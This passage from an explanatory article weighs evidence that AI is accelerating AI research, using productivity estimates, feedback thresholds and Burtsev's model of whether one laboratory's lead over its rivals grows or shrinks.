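Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from its own employees' self-reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found a self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers, which would give 2% to 4% a point. On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, each would have added about 15%, which is the threshold.

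The threshold is uncertain. It is based on the assumption that methods improve threefold a year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold. If methods improved tenfold and research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%. Research effort may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

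Other measurements by the developers support the same conclusion but are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that the lines of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its models from 2025. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their calculation is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

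Feedback might also come in bursts. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, but even making it free would cut the total only by half. Progress would speed up, then stall until AI could help with the other stage, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when researchers make a model run faster, and less where checking is hard, as when they design a new kind of model. Scores on easily checked tasks such as mathematics could therefore jump while broader abilities rose steadily.

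Whether a leader pulls away depends on how much of its improvement reaches rivals. Burtsev's model has a number for each laboratory that measures how strongly an improvement feeds into its own later research, after allowing for the growing difficulty of progress. Above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. Improvements can also pass between laboratories. If the laboratories are identical and improvements spread without delay, the model gives the following:

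| Laboratories | Feedback within each | Feedback from each rival | Number for the whole field | Number for the gap between two laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In the second row, going from three laboratories to six makes the field self-amplifying, although no laboratory would be on its own. The gap between any two laboratories still shrinks because each learns from the other. In the third row, laboratories learn nothing from one another, so any lead grows. In the last row, each laboratory's own feedback is above 1, but rivals learn enough from one another to close the gap. A leader pulls away only if its own feedback exceeds the feedback a rival gets from it by more than 1.

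Even then, the length of the development cycle limits how fast a lead can grow. In Burtsev's model, the fastest possible growth rate is the natural logarithm of the feedback number divided by the length of the cycle. With a six-month cycle, a lead takes at least 1.9 years to double if the feedback number is 1.2, and at least six months if it is 2. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise concludes that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time each feedback loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose capability doubles with each cycle. If every cycle takes six months, growth is exponential, but if the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles would fit into a year.

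Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill could open a large gap in capabilities if progress accelerated. The scores to June 2026 don't clearly show this. Anthropic closed a 5.7-point gap while AI was becoming more useful in research, but Google and xAI fell further behind OpenAI. Feedback from AI into AI research is the condition most likely to make a close race lopsided, but the evidence that this has started is weak, partly because the companies hold most of the data.
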